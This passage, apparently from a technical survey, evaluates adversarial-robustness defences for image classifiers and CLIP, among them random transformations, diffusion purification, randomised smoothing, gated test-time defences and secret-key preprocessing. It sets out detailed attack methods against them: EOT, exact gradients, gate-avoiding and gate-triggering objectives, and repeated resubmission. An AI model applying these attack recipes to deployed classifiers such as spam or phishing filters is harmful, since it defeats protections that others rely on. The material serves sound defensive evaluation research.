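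The original evaluation of BaRT used BPDA, with a small neural network trained to imitate each transformation. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT and compared these BPDA gradients with other gradients. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 40 steps of PGD with EOT.

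| Gradient used in the attack | All transformations | Differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Imitation networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact wherever one exists | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The imitation networks did worse than pretending that the transformations did nothing, partly because each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on inputs within about 11 pixels, while a crop can move content much further.

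Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this kind they could, using only differentiable transformations and tuning their settings with an automated search. Its accuracy on Imagenette was 89.04% without an attack, 70.79% under ordinary EOT, and 6.34% under their own attack.

That attack changes what the attacker averages. Ordinary EOT averages the losses of the separate draws. The new attack averages the class scores first and then raises a simpler loss, the highest wrong score minus the correct one:

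$$\max_{i\neq y} \bar z_i - \bar z_y, \qquad \bar z = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f(T_{r_j}(x))$$

Its gradient varied less from draw to draw. The attack also gives more weight to gradients that flow through the network's shortcut connections, and it combines several running averages of past steps. It depends heavily on those averages, since accuracy fell only to 51% without them. Accuracy levelled off only after more than 1,000 steps.

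On Imagenette, AutoAttack with ten draws per step left 85.46% accuracy, making it weaker than both ordinary EOT and the new attack. Its component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which may come from one unlucky draw when the defence is random. The choice of attack mattered much less on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 33.83% under ordinary EOT and 29.91% under the new attack. An adversarially trained model without random transformations kept 37.10% accuracy on Imagenette and 45.30% on CIFAR-10.

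### Why random changes add so little

Randomness can affect an attack only if it changes the classifier's answers, and a classifier whose answers vary makes mistakes on clean images. Gao and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off in a simple setting. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier predicts the class from the number's sign. The defence adds a random number averaging 1 to the input. For an attack budget of 0.5 and a random number with standard deviation 1, their formulas give the following.

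| System | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, threshold adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| The same, voting over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the random shift seems to help a little. The last column also counts the inputs that the system gets wrong without an attack. By that measure, the shift makes the system worse until voting removes its effect completely.

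Their experiments show the same tension in real networks. With up to six of BaRT's transformations, fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, and attacks then succeeded almost every time. CLIP already seems similarly insensitive to light noise, which barely changed its clean or robust accuracy in Xing and colleagues' tests.

### Fixing the seed

An evaluator can test what randomness contributes to a defence by fixing the seed, so that every image gets the same noise. An attacker who knows the seed doesn't need to average over random draws. If accuracy under attack barely changes, the randomness wasn't protecting the model. If accuracy collapses, the defence depended on the attacker being unable to predict the draw. Any accuracy that remains may still come from faulty gradients, since the test rules out only randomness as the cause.

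Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, compared fixed and random noise in three defences. An energy-based purifier was almost exactly as robust with fixed noise as with random noise. So was a defence that takes a vote over noisy copies, once it used about five copies. The diffusion purifier DiffPure scored 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise each time. They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. But later attacks left DiffPure with far less than 88%, so the experiment compares the versions under a weak attack and gives little evidence of how robust any of them is.

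Fixing the noise also makes a brute-force check possible. Lucas and colleagues restrict the perturbation to between one and six directions, test a grid of points within them, and see whether PGD finds the same vulnerable images. On an undefended network, PGD from a single start found 92% of the images known to be vulnerable. On k-Winners-Take-All, a defence already known to obfuscate gradients, PGD found 63% and the grid found 95%.

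### Repeated attempts

Fresh randomness gives an attacker another chance with every submission. Suppose the system misclassifies an altered image on 20% of draws. A single test will probably record a success for the defence. If the attacker submits the same file ten times and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one misclassification is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

An attacker can submit the same image ten times to a defence that adds random noise, and succeed if any one answer is wrong. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor". The attacker needs no gradients and no further changes to the image. With fixed noise, the defence would give the same answer all ten times, so the random version can only be weaker against this attacker.

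Voting helps the defender when most draws are classified correctly. Suppose the system classifies 11 random copies of an input and returns the majority answer, and all the errors fall on the same wrong class. At a 20% error rate per draw, the vote is wrong about 1.2% of the time, and voting cuts the chance that at least one of ten submissions succeeds from 89% to 11%. But if the attacker raises the error rate per draw to 60%, the vote is wrong 75% of the time. Voting makes the system more predictable in both cases, which helps the attacker once most draws are wrong.

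Limiting the number of attempts reduces the risk less than one might expect. An attack with a 20% chance of success on each try has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. A login system can lock an account after failed attempts, but Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out in *DiffBreak* that a spam or phishing filter doesn't track them, so senders can retry as often as they like. A defender could derive the random seed from the image so that identical files get identical noise, but the attacker could then get new noise by changing one pixel by one brightness level.

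Results for random defences should therefore state how they count success over repeated draws. For the image above, average accuracy over draws is 80%, the chance of surviving ten tries is 11%, and a vote over many draws is almost always right. If draws are independent, an attacker who needs only one success does best to resubmit the image with the highest error rate per draw, however many tries there are. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest instead that such an attacker would use a very different attack from EOT. EOT's objective is slightly wrong for this purpose because it raises the average loss, which a few draws with an enormous loss can dominate.

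### Purifying with a diffusion model

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure as a way to put a pretrained image generator in front of an unchanged classifier. It works as follows:

1. Scale the image down slightly and add Gaussian noise: $x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\;n$, where $n$ is standard Gaussian noise and $a$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases.
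2. Run the diffusion model backwards, removing a little noise at each step until the image looks clean.
3. Classify the result.

The noise is meant to mask the perturbation. *MANI-Pure* (2025), a later purifier, uses a common noise schedule in which 100 noising steps bring $a$ to about 0.90. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32, while a perturbation of 8/255 amounts to 0.06. Less noise would leave more of the perturbation in place, but with more noise the denoiser may rebuild the image as something else.

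A perturbation much weaker than the noise can still succeed because it is present in every draw, while the noise differs each time. The denoiser, like the classifier, is a neural network that an attack can mislead. Kassis and colleagues show that an attack with correct gradients pushes the whole denoising path towards images that the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem describes what the attack optimises, but experiments are needed to measure how well it works.

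### Costly gradients that are easy to get wrong

Every draw in EOT requires a full forward and backward pass through the purification process. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) ran PGD on 512 images for 200 steps with 20 draws per step, or about two million purifications for one row of a results table. Checkpointing solves the memory problem but does not reduce the running time.

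Recomputing steps can also introduce errors, because each recomputed step has to match the original. Kassis and colleagues found several mismatches in earlier code. A popular library for simulating diffusion rounded the time points slightly differently in the forward and backward passes. Some purifiers use random numbers in their guidance, which steers the denoising towards the input, and the backward pass has to reuse the same numbers. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so the default setting that inflated CLIPure's figures can also leave it out of the attacker's gradient calculation.

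MimicDiffusion generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that omits the guidance gradient has no useful signal. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% when they restored the missing gradients and used 128 draws both for the attack and for the final majority vote.

### How DiffPure's robust accuracy fell

All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The last two rows use a larger classifier than the others.

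| Evaluation | Attack | Draws per step | Final test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 20 | one draw | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps | 20 | one draw | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | exact gradients, 100 steps | 20 | separate validation | 41.76% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact gradients, 20 steps | 10 | broken if any of 20 draws fails | 30.86% |
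| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact gradients, up to 100 steps | 10 | broken if any of 10 draws fails | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | the same | 10 | majority of 10 draws | 39.45% |

For the larger classifier, *ADBM* reports a similar fall, from 71.29% in the original evaluation to 51.13% with Lee and Kim's attack and 45.83% with full gradients. So the figure has changed fairly little since 2023, apart from the effect of changes in the final test. Better gradients still made a large difference under a strict final test, and the 30.86% is 25 points below what an earlier group measured under the same rule.

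The 17.19% may not show what ten real submissions achieve. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that testing one draw hides the risk of an attacker resubmitting the same image, and Kassis's group adopted a similar rule. As Kassis's group describes it, the evaluator checks ten draws at every attack step, so over 100 steps an image can face 1,000 draws instead of ten. Even an image that is misclassified on only 0.1% of draws would then be misclassified at least once with probability 63%. To measure the effect of ten real submissions, the evaluator should test the finished image on ten fresh draws. The majority-vote figure is much less sensitive to the repeated checks.

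A single success during an attack can also mislead. *DiffAttack* reported that its attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. Du and colleagues applied a separate validation procedure to the same attack and obtained 61.57%. One possible reason for the difference is that an image that fooled the defence on one random draw failed on the next.

Evaluators also disagree about whether diffusion purifiers need special attacks. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over all random draws can be ineffective, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable draws. Kassis and colleagues found that, with corrected gradients, this attack beat the standard one on DiffPure by 1.17 points under a majority vote, or three images out of 256. It did worse on a guided purifier, leaving accuracy at 25.39%, compared with 16.80% for the standard attack. Correct gradients seem to matter more than the special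 design, at least for these two purifiers.

Voting gave DiffPure some protection against small per-pixel changes. Kassis's group overcame it with smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, which noise masks less easily. Even with voting, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 3.13% on CIFAR-10 with 128 draws and to 0% on ImageNet. This attack limits a measure of perceived difference rather than the change to each pixel, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those at 8/255.

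### Recent evaluations

Some newer purifiers are evaluated with less demanding tests than those used in 2023. *NADD* (2026) runs 200 steps with 20 draws on CIFAR-10, or 4,000 gradients per image. *MANI-Pure* uses ten steps with ten draws in its PGD test, or 100 gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences and that PGD with EOT is more effective, but uses AutoAttack with full gradients to allow comparison with adversarial training. *PurSAMERE* removes the randomness by revealing the seed, but computes the attack with BPDA, which approximates the gradient. It runs up to 200 steps to compensate, but extra steps won't help if the approximate gradient points in the wrong direction.

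Computing demands still limit what gets tested, including outside image classification. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA combined with EOT instead of exact gradients because differentiating through the denoising takes too much computation. It leaves one rival defence out of the adaptive test because that defence needs three diffusion passes per evaluation.

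The type of limit on the perturbation can also matter. Wesego and Rooshenas find that the basic version of TARO has more trouble when the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length than when it applies to each pixel.

### Randomised smoothing proves a bound

Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but it comes with a proof. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the top class and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with Euclidean length below

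$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the winner. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, and the Euclidean length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

Altering the image by $\delta$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small, the old and new clouds overlap so much that no classifier can answer very differently on them. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker found $\delta$, so it covers attackers who know the weights, $\sigma$ and the whole procedure, as well as attacks not yet invented.

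The guarantee often covers only small perturbations. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $R$ is 0.32. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, well above $R$. To stay within $R$, each value can change by at most about 1.5/255. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the limit is 0.2/255, less than one brightness level.

The defender estimates $p_A$ and $p_B$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, and the system abstains when the vote is too close. The sample must also be random. Lucas and colleagues explain that if the defender fixes the seed and the attacker knows it, the estimates are no longer valid and the certificate is lost, although PGD did no better against the fixed version in their tests.

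For the bound to be useful, the classifier has to work on noisy images. The defender can train the classifier on such images or place a diffusion model in front of it to remove the noise. The second option uses the same operations as DiffPure, and the proof still applies because it treats the denoiser and the classifier as one function. However, Kassis and colleagues note that certification takes thousands of draws per image, whereas DiffPure classifies only one.

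## Attacking defences that first decide whether to act

DiffPure and randomised smoothing process every image in the same way. Many recent defences for CLIP have a gate instead. They take a measurement of the incoming image and intervene only if it looks suspicious, because altering clean images causes errors. But the gate also gives the attacker a second way to succeed. Suppose the defence acts when its measurement $m(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. The system then computes

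$$D(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } m(x) \le t\\ f(T(x)) & \text{if } m(x) > t \end{cases}$$

The attacker can keep the measurement below the threshold that triggers the correction and fool the underlying model, or push the measurement above the threshold and make the correction go wrong. Either is enough, and the attacker can try both on every image. Below the threshold, the image goes to plain CLIP, which PGD with a budget of 4/255 defeats almost every time, so the defence then depends entirely on the threshold test catching the attack.

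| Defence | What the gate measures | When the defence acts | What an attacker must do to prevent this |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | how far random noise shifts the embedding | shift below 0.2 | make the image more sensitive to noise |
| ATAC | how closely the embedding drifts of five altered copies agree | average cosine above 0.85 | make the drifts scatter |
| CSR | cosine between the embeddings of the image and a blurred copy | cosine below a threshold | make the two embeddings agree |

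When the gate stops the counterattack, the random noise TTC added for the measurement stays in the image. But with random noise alone, accuracy against an attack of 4/255 is only 0.06%.

Gates can look very reliable in ordinary tests. Su and Balogh report an area under the curve of nearly 1 for ATAC's measurement, meaning a randomly chosen attacked image almost always scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which proposes another test-time defence for CLIP, also plots detection curves for 16 datasets and several sizes of CLIP. Such a curve describes only the attacked images used to compute it, and the attacks used for ATAC's curve were not designed to control the measurement.

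### Combining the two goals

An attacker who wants to control the gate adds its measurement to the objective:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{avoid the correction:}\quad & \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) - \lambda\, m(x+\delta)\\
\text{trigger the correction:}\quad & \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(T(x+\delta)), y\big) + \lambda\, m(x+\delta)
\end{aligned}$$

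The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of the gate relative to the classification loss. With $\lambda = 0$, the avoiding attack is the same as the defence-unaware attack. For TTC and CSR, which act on low values, the signs of the gate terms reverse.

The weight matters because the two goals can conflict. Let $g$ be the gradient of the classification loss, $h$ the gradient of whatever the attacker wants from the gate, and $c$ the cosine of the angle between them. A small step along $g + \lambda h$ changes the loss in proportion to $\|g\|^2 + \lambda\, g\cdot h$ and the gate measurement in proportion to $g \cdot h + \lambda \|h\|^2$. If $c$ is negative, both improve only when

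$$|c|\,\frac{\|g\|}{\|h\|} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{1}{|c|}\,\frac{\|g\|}{\|h\|}$$

Suppose the gate's gradient is ten times as long as the loss gradient and the cosine is −0.5. The weight then has to lie between 0.05 and 0.2. At 0.01, the step raises the loss but moves the gate measurement the wrong way. At 1, it improves the measurement but lowers the loss, so the attack makes CLIP more confident in the right answer. An evaluator who tried only that weight could find that the adaptive attack did less damage than plain PGD and wrongly conclude that the defence was robust. (PGD uses only the signs of the combined gradient, which changes the exact limits but not the problem.)

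A single fixed weight is unlikely to work throughout the attack. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is tiny while the model is confident and correct, and it grows as the attack succeeds, so the useful range of weights changes between steps and between images. The evaluator can try several weights on each image and keep any perturbation that works, or remove the component of one gradient that opposes the other.

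It also helps to stop optimising each term of the loss once its goal is met. The defence doesn't correct an image below the threshold, however far below it is, so the attacker can replace $m$ with $\max(0, m-t)$ in the avoiding attack. Similarly, once the model scores a wrong class highest by a safe margin, increasing the loss further only uses up budget that the attacker could use on the gate.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR) argues for its defence partly from a conflict between two gradients. It reports that the gradient that makes an image more adversarial has a consistently negative cosine similarity with the gradient that confines the perturbation to low frequencies, and calls this an inherent incompatibility. A negative cosine makes the attack harder, but unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, a small step along some weighted sum of them still advances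 both goals.

CSR also relies on the blurred copy both in the gate, which compares the image with it, and in the correction, which moves the image's embedding towards it. If an attacker can make CLIP misclassify the blurred copy as well, the gate may let the image through uncorrected because the two embeddings agree. If it doesn't, the correction pulls the image's embedding towards a wrong answer. The attacker can use high-frequency changes to fool CLIP on the image itself and weaker low-frequency changes to shift the blurred copy's embedding. An experiment would be needed to show whether a budget of 4/255 is enough for both.

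### The attack TTC's designers proposed

Xing and colleagues describe an adaptive attack on TTC in their appendix. Its objective is the loss after the counterattack. The counterattack is itself a search, so they approximate it with a single step:

$$\varphi(x) \approx x + \delta_0 + \eta\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\big\|E(x+\delta_0) - E(x)\big\|$$

Here $E$ is the image encoder, $\delta_0$ is random noise and $\eta$ is the step size. At each step of the attack, the attacker would:

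1. Draw new noise $\delta_0$ and add it to the current adversarial image.
2. Calculate which small change to the noisy image would move its embedding furthest from the original's, and take one step in that direction.
3. Classify the resulting image and compute the loss on the correct class.
4. Work backwards through all of this to the submitted image, including through the gradient computed in step 2.
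5. Update the submitted image as in ordinary PGD.

Step 4 requires second derivatives, so PyTorch users need the `create_graph` option. Leaving that option out inflated CLIPure's results. The approximation also omits much of the deployed defence, which takes two or five counterattack steps and averages them, or skips them, depending on the gate. The attack's objective has no gate term, so it does not favour images that TTC would hardly alter.

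Xing and colleagues end their description by stating that an attacker using this objective "may break the counterattacks", but neither the paper's appendix nor the conference version's supplement gives a result for this attack. They still deserve credit for explaining how to attack their own defence.

### Adaptive attacks on TTC and ATAC

Su and Balogh ran both kinds of attack on TTC and on their own defence, ATAC. They call the attack that triggers the correction "lure" and the other "avoid". Both take ten steps, use a budget of 4/255 and give the gate term a weight of 1. The attacker knows ATAC's transformations, threshold and correction strength.

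ATAC's gate is a hard switch, which has no useful derivative. The attack replaces it with a smooth one,

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-40\,(m - 0.85)}}$$

and applies the fraction $s$ of the correction. At a measurement of 0.80, $s$ is 0.12, and at 0.90 it is 0.88, so the stand-in is close to the real gate but still has a slope. The paper describes both attacks as using EOT, but ATAC's five transformations are fixed, and the pseudocode simply differentiates through all of them.

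| Dataset | TTC, plain PGD | TTC, avoid | TTC, lure | ATAC, plain PGD | ATAC, avoid | ATAC, lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.06% | 1.67% | 0.83% | 86.27% | 11.25% | 5.83% |
| Caltech256 | 27.25% | 8.75% | 4.58% | 90.86% | 47.50% | 15.83% |
| Pets | 24.64% | 1.67% | 0.00% | 87.46% | 45.83% | 10.83% |
| Cars | 12.84% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 70.80% | 18.33% | 4.17% |
| Satellite photographs | 13.57% | 1.67% | 0.83% | 66.57% | 9.17% | 6.25% |
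| Textures | 11.40% | 0.83% | 0.42% | 76.06% | 15.42% | 3.33% |
| Average of these rows | 16.46% | 2.43% | 1.11% | 79.67% | 24.58% | 7.71% |

The paper's printed averages differ slightly from the averages calculated from its table rows. The printed averages are 2.78% and 1.28% for TTC under the two adaptive attacks, and 76.67% for ATAC under plain PGD, 24.25% under avoid and 7.21% under lure. These discrepancies are small compared with the drops in accuracy.

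Su and Balogh do not state how many images they used, but every adaptive figure matches a multiple of 1/240 after rounding, which suggests 240 per dataset. If so, the 95% margins of error are about 1.4 points for ATAC's 7.71%, 2.1 points for its 24.58%, and half a point for TTC's 1.11%. For a single dataset, the margin can reach six points. If each figure instead averages three runs on the same 80 images, the margins could be up to 1.7 times as wide. Even then, sampling error could not explain a fall from about 80% to 8%.

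Su and Balogh emphasise that ATAC keeps "nontrivial" robustness and does better than TTC. Both robustness figures are upper bounds from attacks that used ten steps and only one weight, so a better attack could change the ranking. ATAC's designers also ran the attacks on both defences, and they had an incentive to break TTC but not ATAC.

The lure result allows a fairer comparison with adversarial fine-tuning than the headline figures. On the same six datasets, with the same budget and an attacker who knows the whole system, the fine-tuned model PMG-AFT averages 7.6% robust accuracy and ATAC 7.7%. ATAC has higher clean accuracy, 57.3% compared with 34.1%. This would be a real advantage if the two robustness figures were equally reliable, but ten steps of PGD are a more demanding test of a plain network than of one behind a gate and a correction.

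Some of the images that survive may also have been misclassified before the attack. Malik and colleagues examined this problem in Defend-CLIP, another test-time defence. Its measured robustness included images that plain CLIP misclassified and the correction happened to fix, especially on datasets where CLIP does poorly. The correction sometimes fixed a borderline image that nobody had attacked, because averaging over altered copies can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. They therefore attacked only images that plain CLIP classifies correctly, and re-tested all the defences in their main comparison this way.

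Under this protocol, measured robust accuracy cannot exceed plain CLIP's clean accuracy. But an untargeted attack on the remaining images still leaves a trace pointing away from the right answer, which a correction like ATAC's can use.

### Three descriptions of the attack on TTC

The TTC figures are less certain than the ATAC ones because it isn't clear exactly what Su and Balogh attacked. They say their lure attack is the one TTC's designers proposed, and describe it as reducing the distance between the embeddings of the image and its counterattacked version, but the designers' formula contains no such distance. The pseudocode differs from both the description and the formula. It maximises the loss after a counterattack and also rewards a small shift under random noise, the quantity TTC's gate measures.

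The pseudocode updates the counterattack using only the sign of its gradient. The derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker's gradient treats the counterattack as a constant, recomputed at each step. This shortcut leaves out the second derivatives that the designers' formula requires, but TTC's accuracy fell to about 1% anyway. Croce and colleagues took a similar shortcut when they broke closed-loop control.

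TTC's reported settings also differ between experiments. In the main comparison, the counterattack could change each pixel by up to 4/255. The appendix lists a limit of 2/255 for the adaptive test, and the same level of noise for measuring the gate. These lower values could describe the defence or only the attacker's copy of it. If they describe the defence, the fall from 16.46% to 1.11% is partly due to the different settings, and the weaker noise would make the gate trigger more often at the same threshold. Testing the published five-step version at 4/255, with several weights, would resolve this. Given the avoiding attack, TTC is unlikely to do much better, because any image that gets past the gate receives only noise.

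### Why triggering the correction worked better

Triggering the correction did more damage than avoiding it on every dataset where the results differed, even though avoiding it leaves only plain CLIP, which is easy to fool. For ATAC, Su and Balogh explain that an untargeted attack that raises the loss also makes the drifts of the altered copies line up, which triggers the gate.

The weight chosen for the gate term could be another reason. With a weight of zero, the paper's avoiding attack on ATAC is the plain PGD of the main comparison, which leaves 79.67%. A weight of 1 lowers this to 24.58%, so the term clearly matters, but the paper gives no results for other weights. The term also keeps rewarding the attacker for scattering the drifts after the image has passed the threshold, when it would be better to focus on fooling CLIP.

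If the untargeted loss is what conflicts with the gate, the natural next step is to combine the gate term with a targeted attack. Two datasets appear both in these experiments and in Su and Balogh's tests of targeted PGD:

| Attack at 4/255 | ATAC on CIFAR-100 | ATAC on textures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 86.27% | 76.06% |
| Targeted PGD, no knowledge of ATAC | 18.02% | 19.95% |
| Avoid | 11.25% | 15.42% |
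| Lure | 5.83% | 3.33% |

So on these two datasets, changing the attacker's goal accounts for most of the fall, and knowing the defence accounts for the rest.

Su and Balogh suggest that the lure attack succeeds because it finds changes that mirroring and rotation do less to undo. ATAC's large multiplier may also help the attack. Once the gate triggers, the system adds seven times the average drift to the embedding, so an attacker who can steer the drift can strongly influence the answer.

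### Is 0.65 seconds a burden?

Attacking ATAC took about 0.65 seconds per image, compared with 0.15 for the lure attack on TTC. Su and Balogh count the slower attack as an added practical benefit of ATAC. At 0.65 seconds per image, one machine can attack 1,000 images in 11 minutes and a million in about seven and a half days. An attacker who needs only one image could repeat the attack with 100 different weights and starting points in just over a minute.

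R-TPT, the prompt-tuning defence that Su and Balogh use as a baseline, takes about 0.92 seconds to classify each image, whether or not it has been attacked. This is longer than an attacker needs to break ATAC on one image. Athalye and colleagues do not include the defender's computing time in the threat model.

### What it costs to change the gate

A defender could respond to the attack that avoids triggering the defence by intervening more often. Xing and colleagues varied TTC's threshold, and their results show the drawback of more frequent intervention. Their tests used a two-step counterattack and plain PGD with a budget of 1/255.

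| Threshold | Average robust accuracy | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.56% | 61.63% |
| 0.10 | 18.14% | 61.46% |
| 0.20 (standard) | 39.17% | 59.75% |
| 0.30 | 43.89% | 54.18% |
| 0.40 | 44.52% | 47.75% |

At a setting of 0.05, the counterattack hardly ever runs, and robust accuracy is close to the 3.86% for random noise alone. An attacker who can always get past the gate would reduce the defence to roughly this level. At 0.40, the counterattack runs on most images, which removes much of the attacker's opportunity to avoid it but lowers clean accuracy by about 12 points compared with the standard setting. The defender would still face attacks that make the counterattack go wrong.

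The standard threshold misses many attacked images even when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. On CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.40 increases robust accuracy from 28.75% to 52.36%, so the gate must have been letting many attacked images through at 0.20. Xing and colleagues found that noise moves the embeddings of clean ImageNet images less than those of clean images from other datasets, so on ImageNet the gate wrongly flags many clean images as attacked.

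*TTP* (2025) also reports that TTC's gate detects attacks poorly and doesn't carry over well to other datasets and model architectures. *Backdoor as Probe* uses a more accurate undefended model than Xing's group did, and reports that TTC lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet from 68.1% to 54.7%. TTC correctly classifies only 18.4% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 47.0% for averaging over crops and flips, which uses no gate.

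A defence could randomise its measurement to make it harder for attackers to control, but in ATAC this more than halved accuracy, even under an attack that ignores the gate. Su and Balogh replaced ATAC's fixed flips and rotations with random ones to see which transformations the method needs. Under plain PGD on five datasets, accuracy was 33.08% with random transformations and 76.63% with fixed ones. They suggest that the random version transformed the images too little, and stronger random changes might recover some of the loss.

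### The assumption behind the gates

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) re-examines six recent test-time defences for CLIP and finds that they "fail under basic adaptive attacks", so their published robustness was substantially overestimated. All six decide whether to keep or change CLIP's answer by measuring something that is supposed to differ between clean and attacked images. According to the paper, this assumption is their fundamental weakness.

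Its own attack, CLIP-MAD (short for "Manipulating Assumed Difference"), targets the measurement by widening the range of adversarial images so that they no longer show the difference the gate relies on. It takes little compute because it doesn't need the full gradient through the defence, and an evaluator can combine it with existing attacks to strengthen them. In experiments on 13 datasets, CLIP-MAD markedly reduced the robustness of a range of defences. Given these results and those for TTC and ATAC, a badly chosen threshold in one or two methods is unlikely to explain the failures.

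Newer defences mostly change the measurement and keep the assumption. TTP measures how padding the image changes the similarity between embeddings. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, a 2026 paper, objects that TTC's hard, noise-based gate cannot adapt to how badly an image has been corrupted, and proposes a counterattack that draws on several views of the image. A graded response may suit ordinary images better, since a small measurement error no longer switches the whole correction on or off. It also gives the attacker a gradient to follow, which a hard gate does not, so the attack no longer needs a smooth approximation of the gate.

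Keeping the threshold secret offers little protection against the avoiding attack. To preserve clean accuracy, the defence has to leave most clean images alone, so the threshold must lie outside the range in which clean images usually measure. An attacker who knows what the gate measures can estimate that range by running a public copy of CLIP on ordinary photographs, then optimise the adversarial image so that its measurement falls near the middle.

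## Testing whether hidden preprocessing protects

Some secrets leave an attacker more to guess than a gate's threshold does. A defender might pick one of eight published CLIP defences without saying which, leaving an attacker eight possibilities to try. Or the defender might draw a key from a set too large to search and publish everything else, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends. In both cases the attacker lacks the secret, and an evaluator can fairly withhold it in a test. How much the secret protects the system depends on what an attacker can do without it and how quickly they can discover it.

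### The price of not knowing

In the two-number example, the input is $(0.3, 0)$, and the score is $2a+b$ with the defence off and $2a-b$ with it on. An attacker who doesn't know which system is running needs a budget of 0.3 instead of 0.2 to be sure of succeeding on the first attempt. With a budget of 0.25, the attacker may need a second attempt.

Defended and undefended models may also not be equally common. If nine in ten operators run the model without the defence, an attacker who ignores the defence succeeds nine times in ten. The tenth operator is safe from that attacker mainly because the defence is rare.

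A larger set of secrets doesn't necessarily make the attack harder, because the number of secrets matters less than whether a change that defeats one version of the defence fails on the others. Suppose the defence replaces $(a, b)$ with $(a-mb, b)$, where $m$ is one of a million secret values between 0 and 1. The score becomes $2a+(1-2m)b$. Lowering $a$ past 0 and leaving $b$ at 0 defeats every version, which still takes a budget just above 0.3. With a budget of 0.25, an attacker who knows $m$ can break the versions with $m$ below 0.3 or above 0.7. An attacker who doesn't know $m$ can break the same versions in two tries, one with $b$ lowered and one with $b$ raised.

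### One image against several candidates

An attacker with a list of candidate operations $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and only one attempt usually averages the loss over the list, but this can select an image that fools fewer systems than another image within the budget. For the original pair of systems and a budget of 0.32, lowering $a$ fully and leaving $b$ alone gives a score of −0.04 on both, so both fail. Also moving $b$ to the end of its range gives −0.36 on one and 0.28 on the other, so only one fails. The two-class cross-entropy loss for a score $s$ is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, which averages 0.713 for the first change and 0.726 for the second. Maximising the average loss therefore selects the second change, even though it fools only one system.

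An attacker who wants to fool every candidate can raise the weakest result instead:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \min_{j}\; \Big[\max_{i \ne y} z_i^{(j)}(x+\delta) - z_y^{(j)}(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $z^{(j)}$ stands for the class scores when operation $T_j$ is in place. Once this value is positive, the image fools all $n$ systems.

Tests of hidden preprocessing should also include the undefended model. *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) describes adversarial images that were built with an approximation of JPEG compression and stopped working when the defender didn't compress them.

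### A key that scrambles every block

Most published measurements of attacks under this kind of uncertainty concern keys. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, divide an image into small blocks and transform the numbers in every block the same way, using one of three methods. A block of 4 by 4 pixels with three colours holds 48 numbers. Pixel Shuffling puts them in a secret order. Bit Flipping replaces a secret half of them with 255 minus their value. FFX Encryption also selects half and replaces them with encrypted values from a lookup table.

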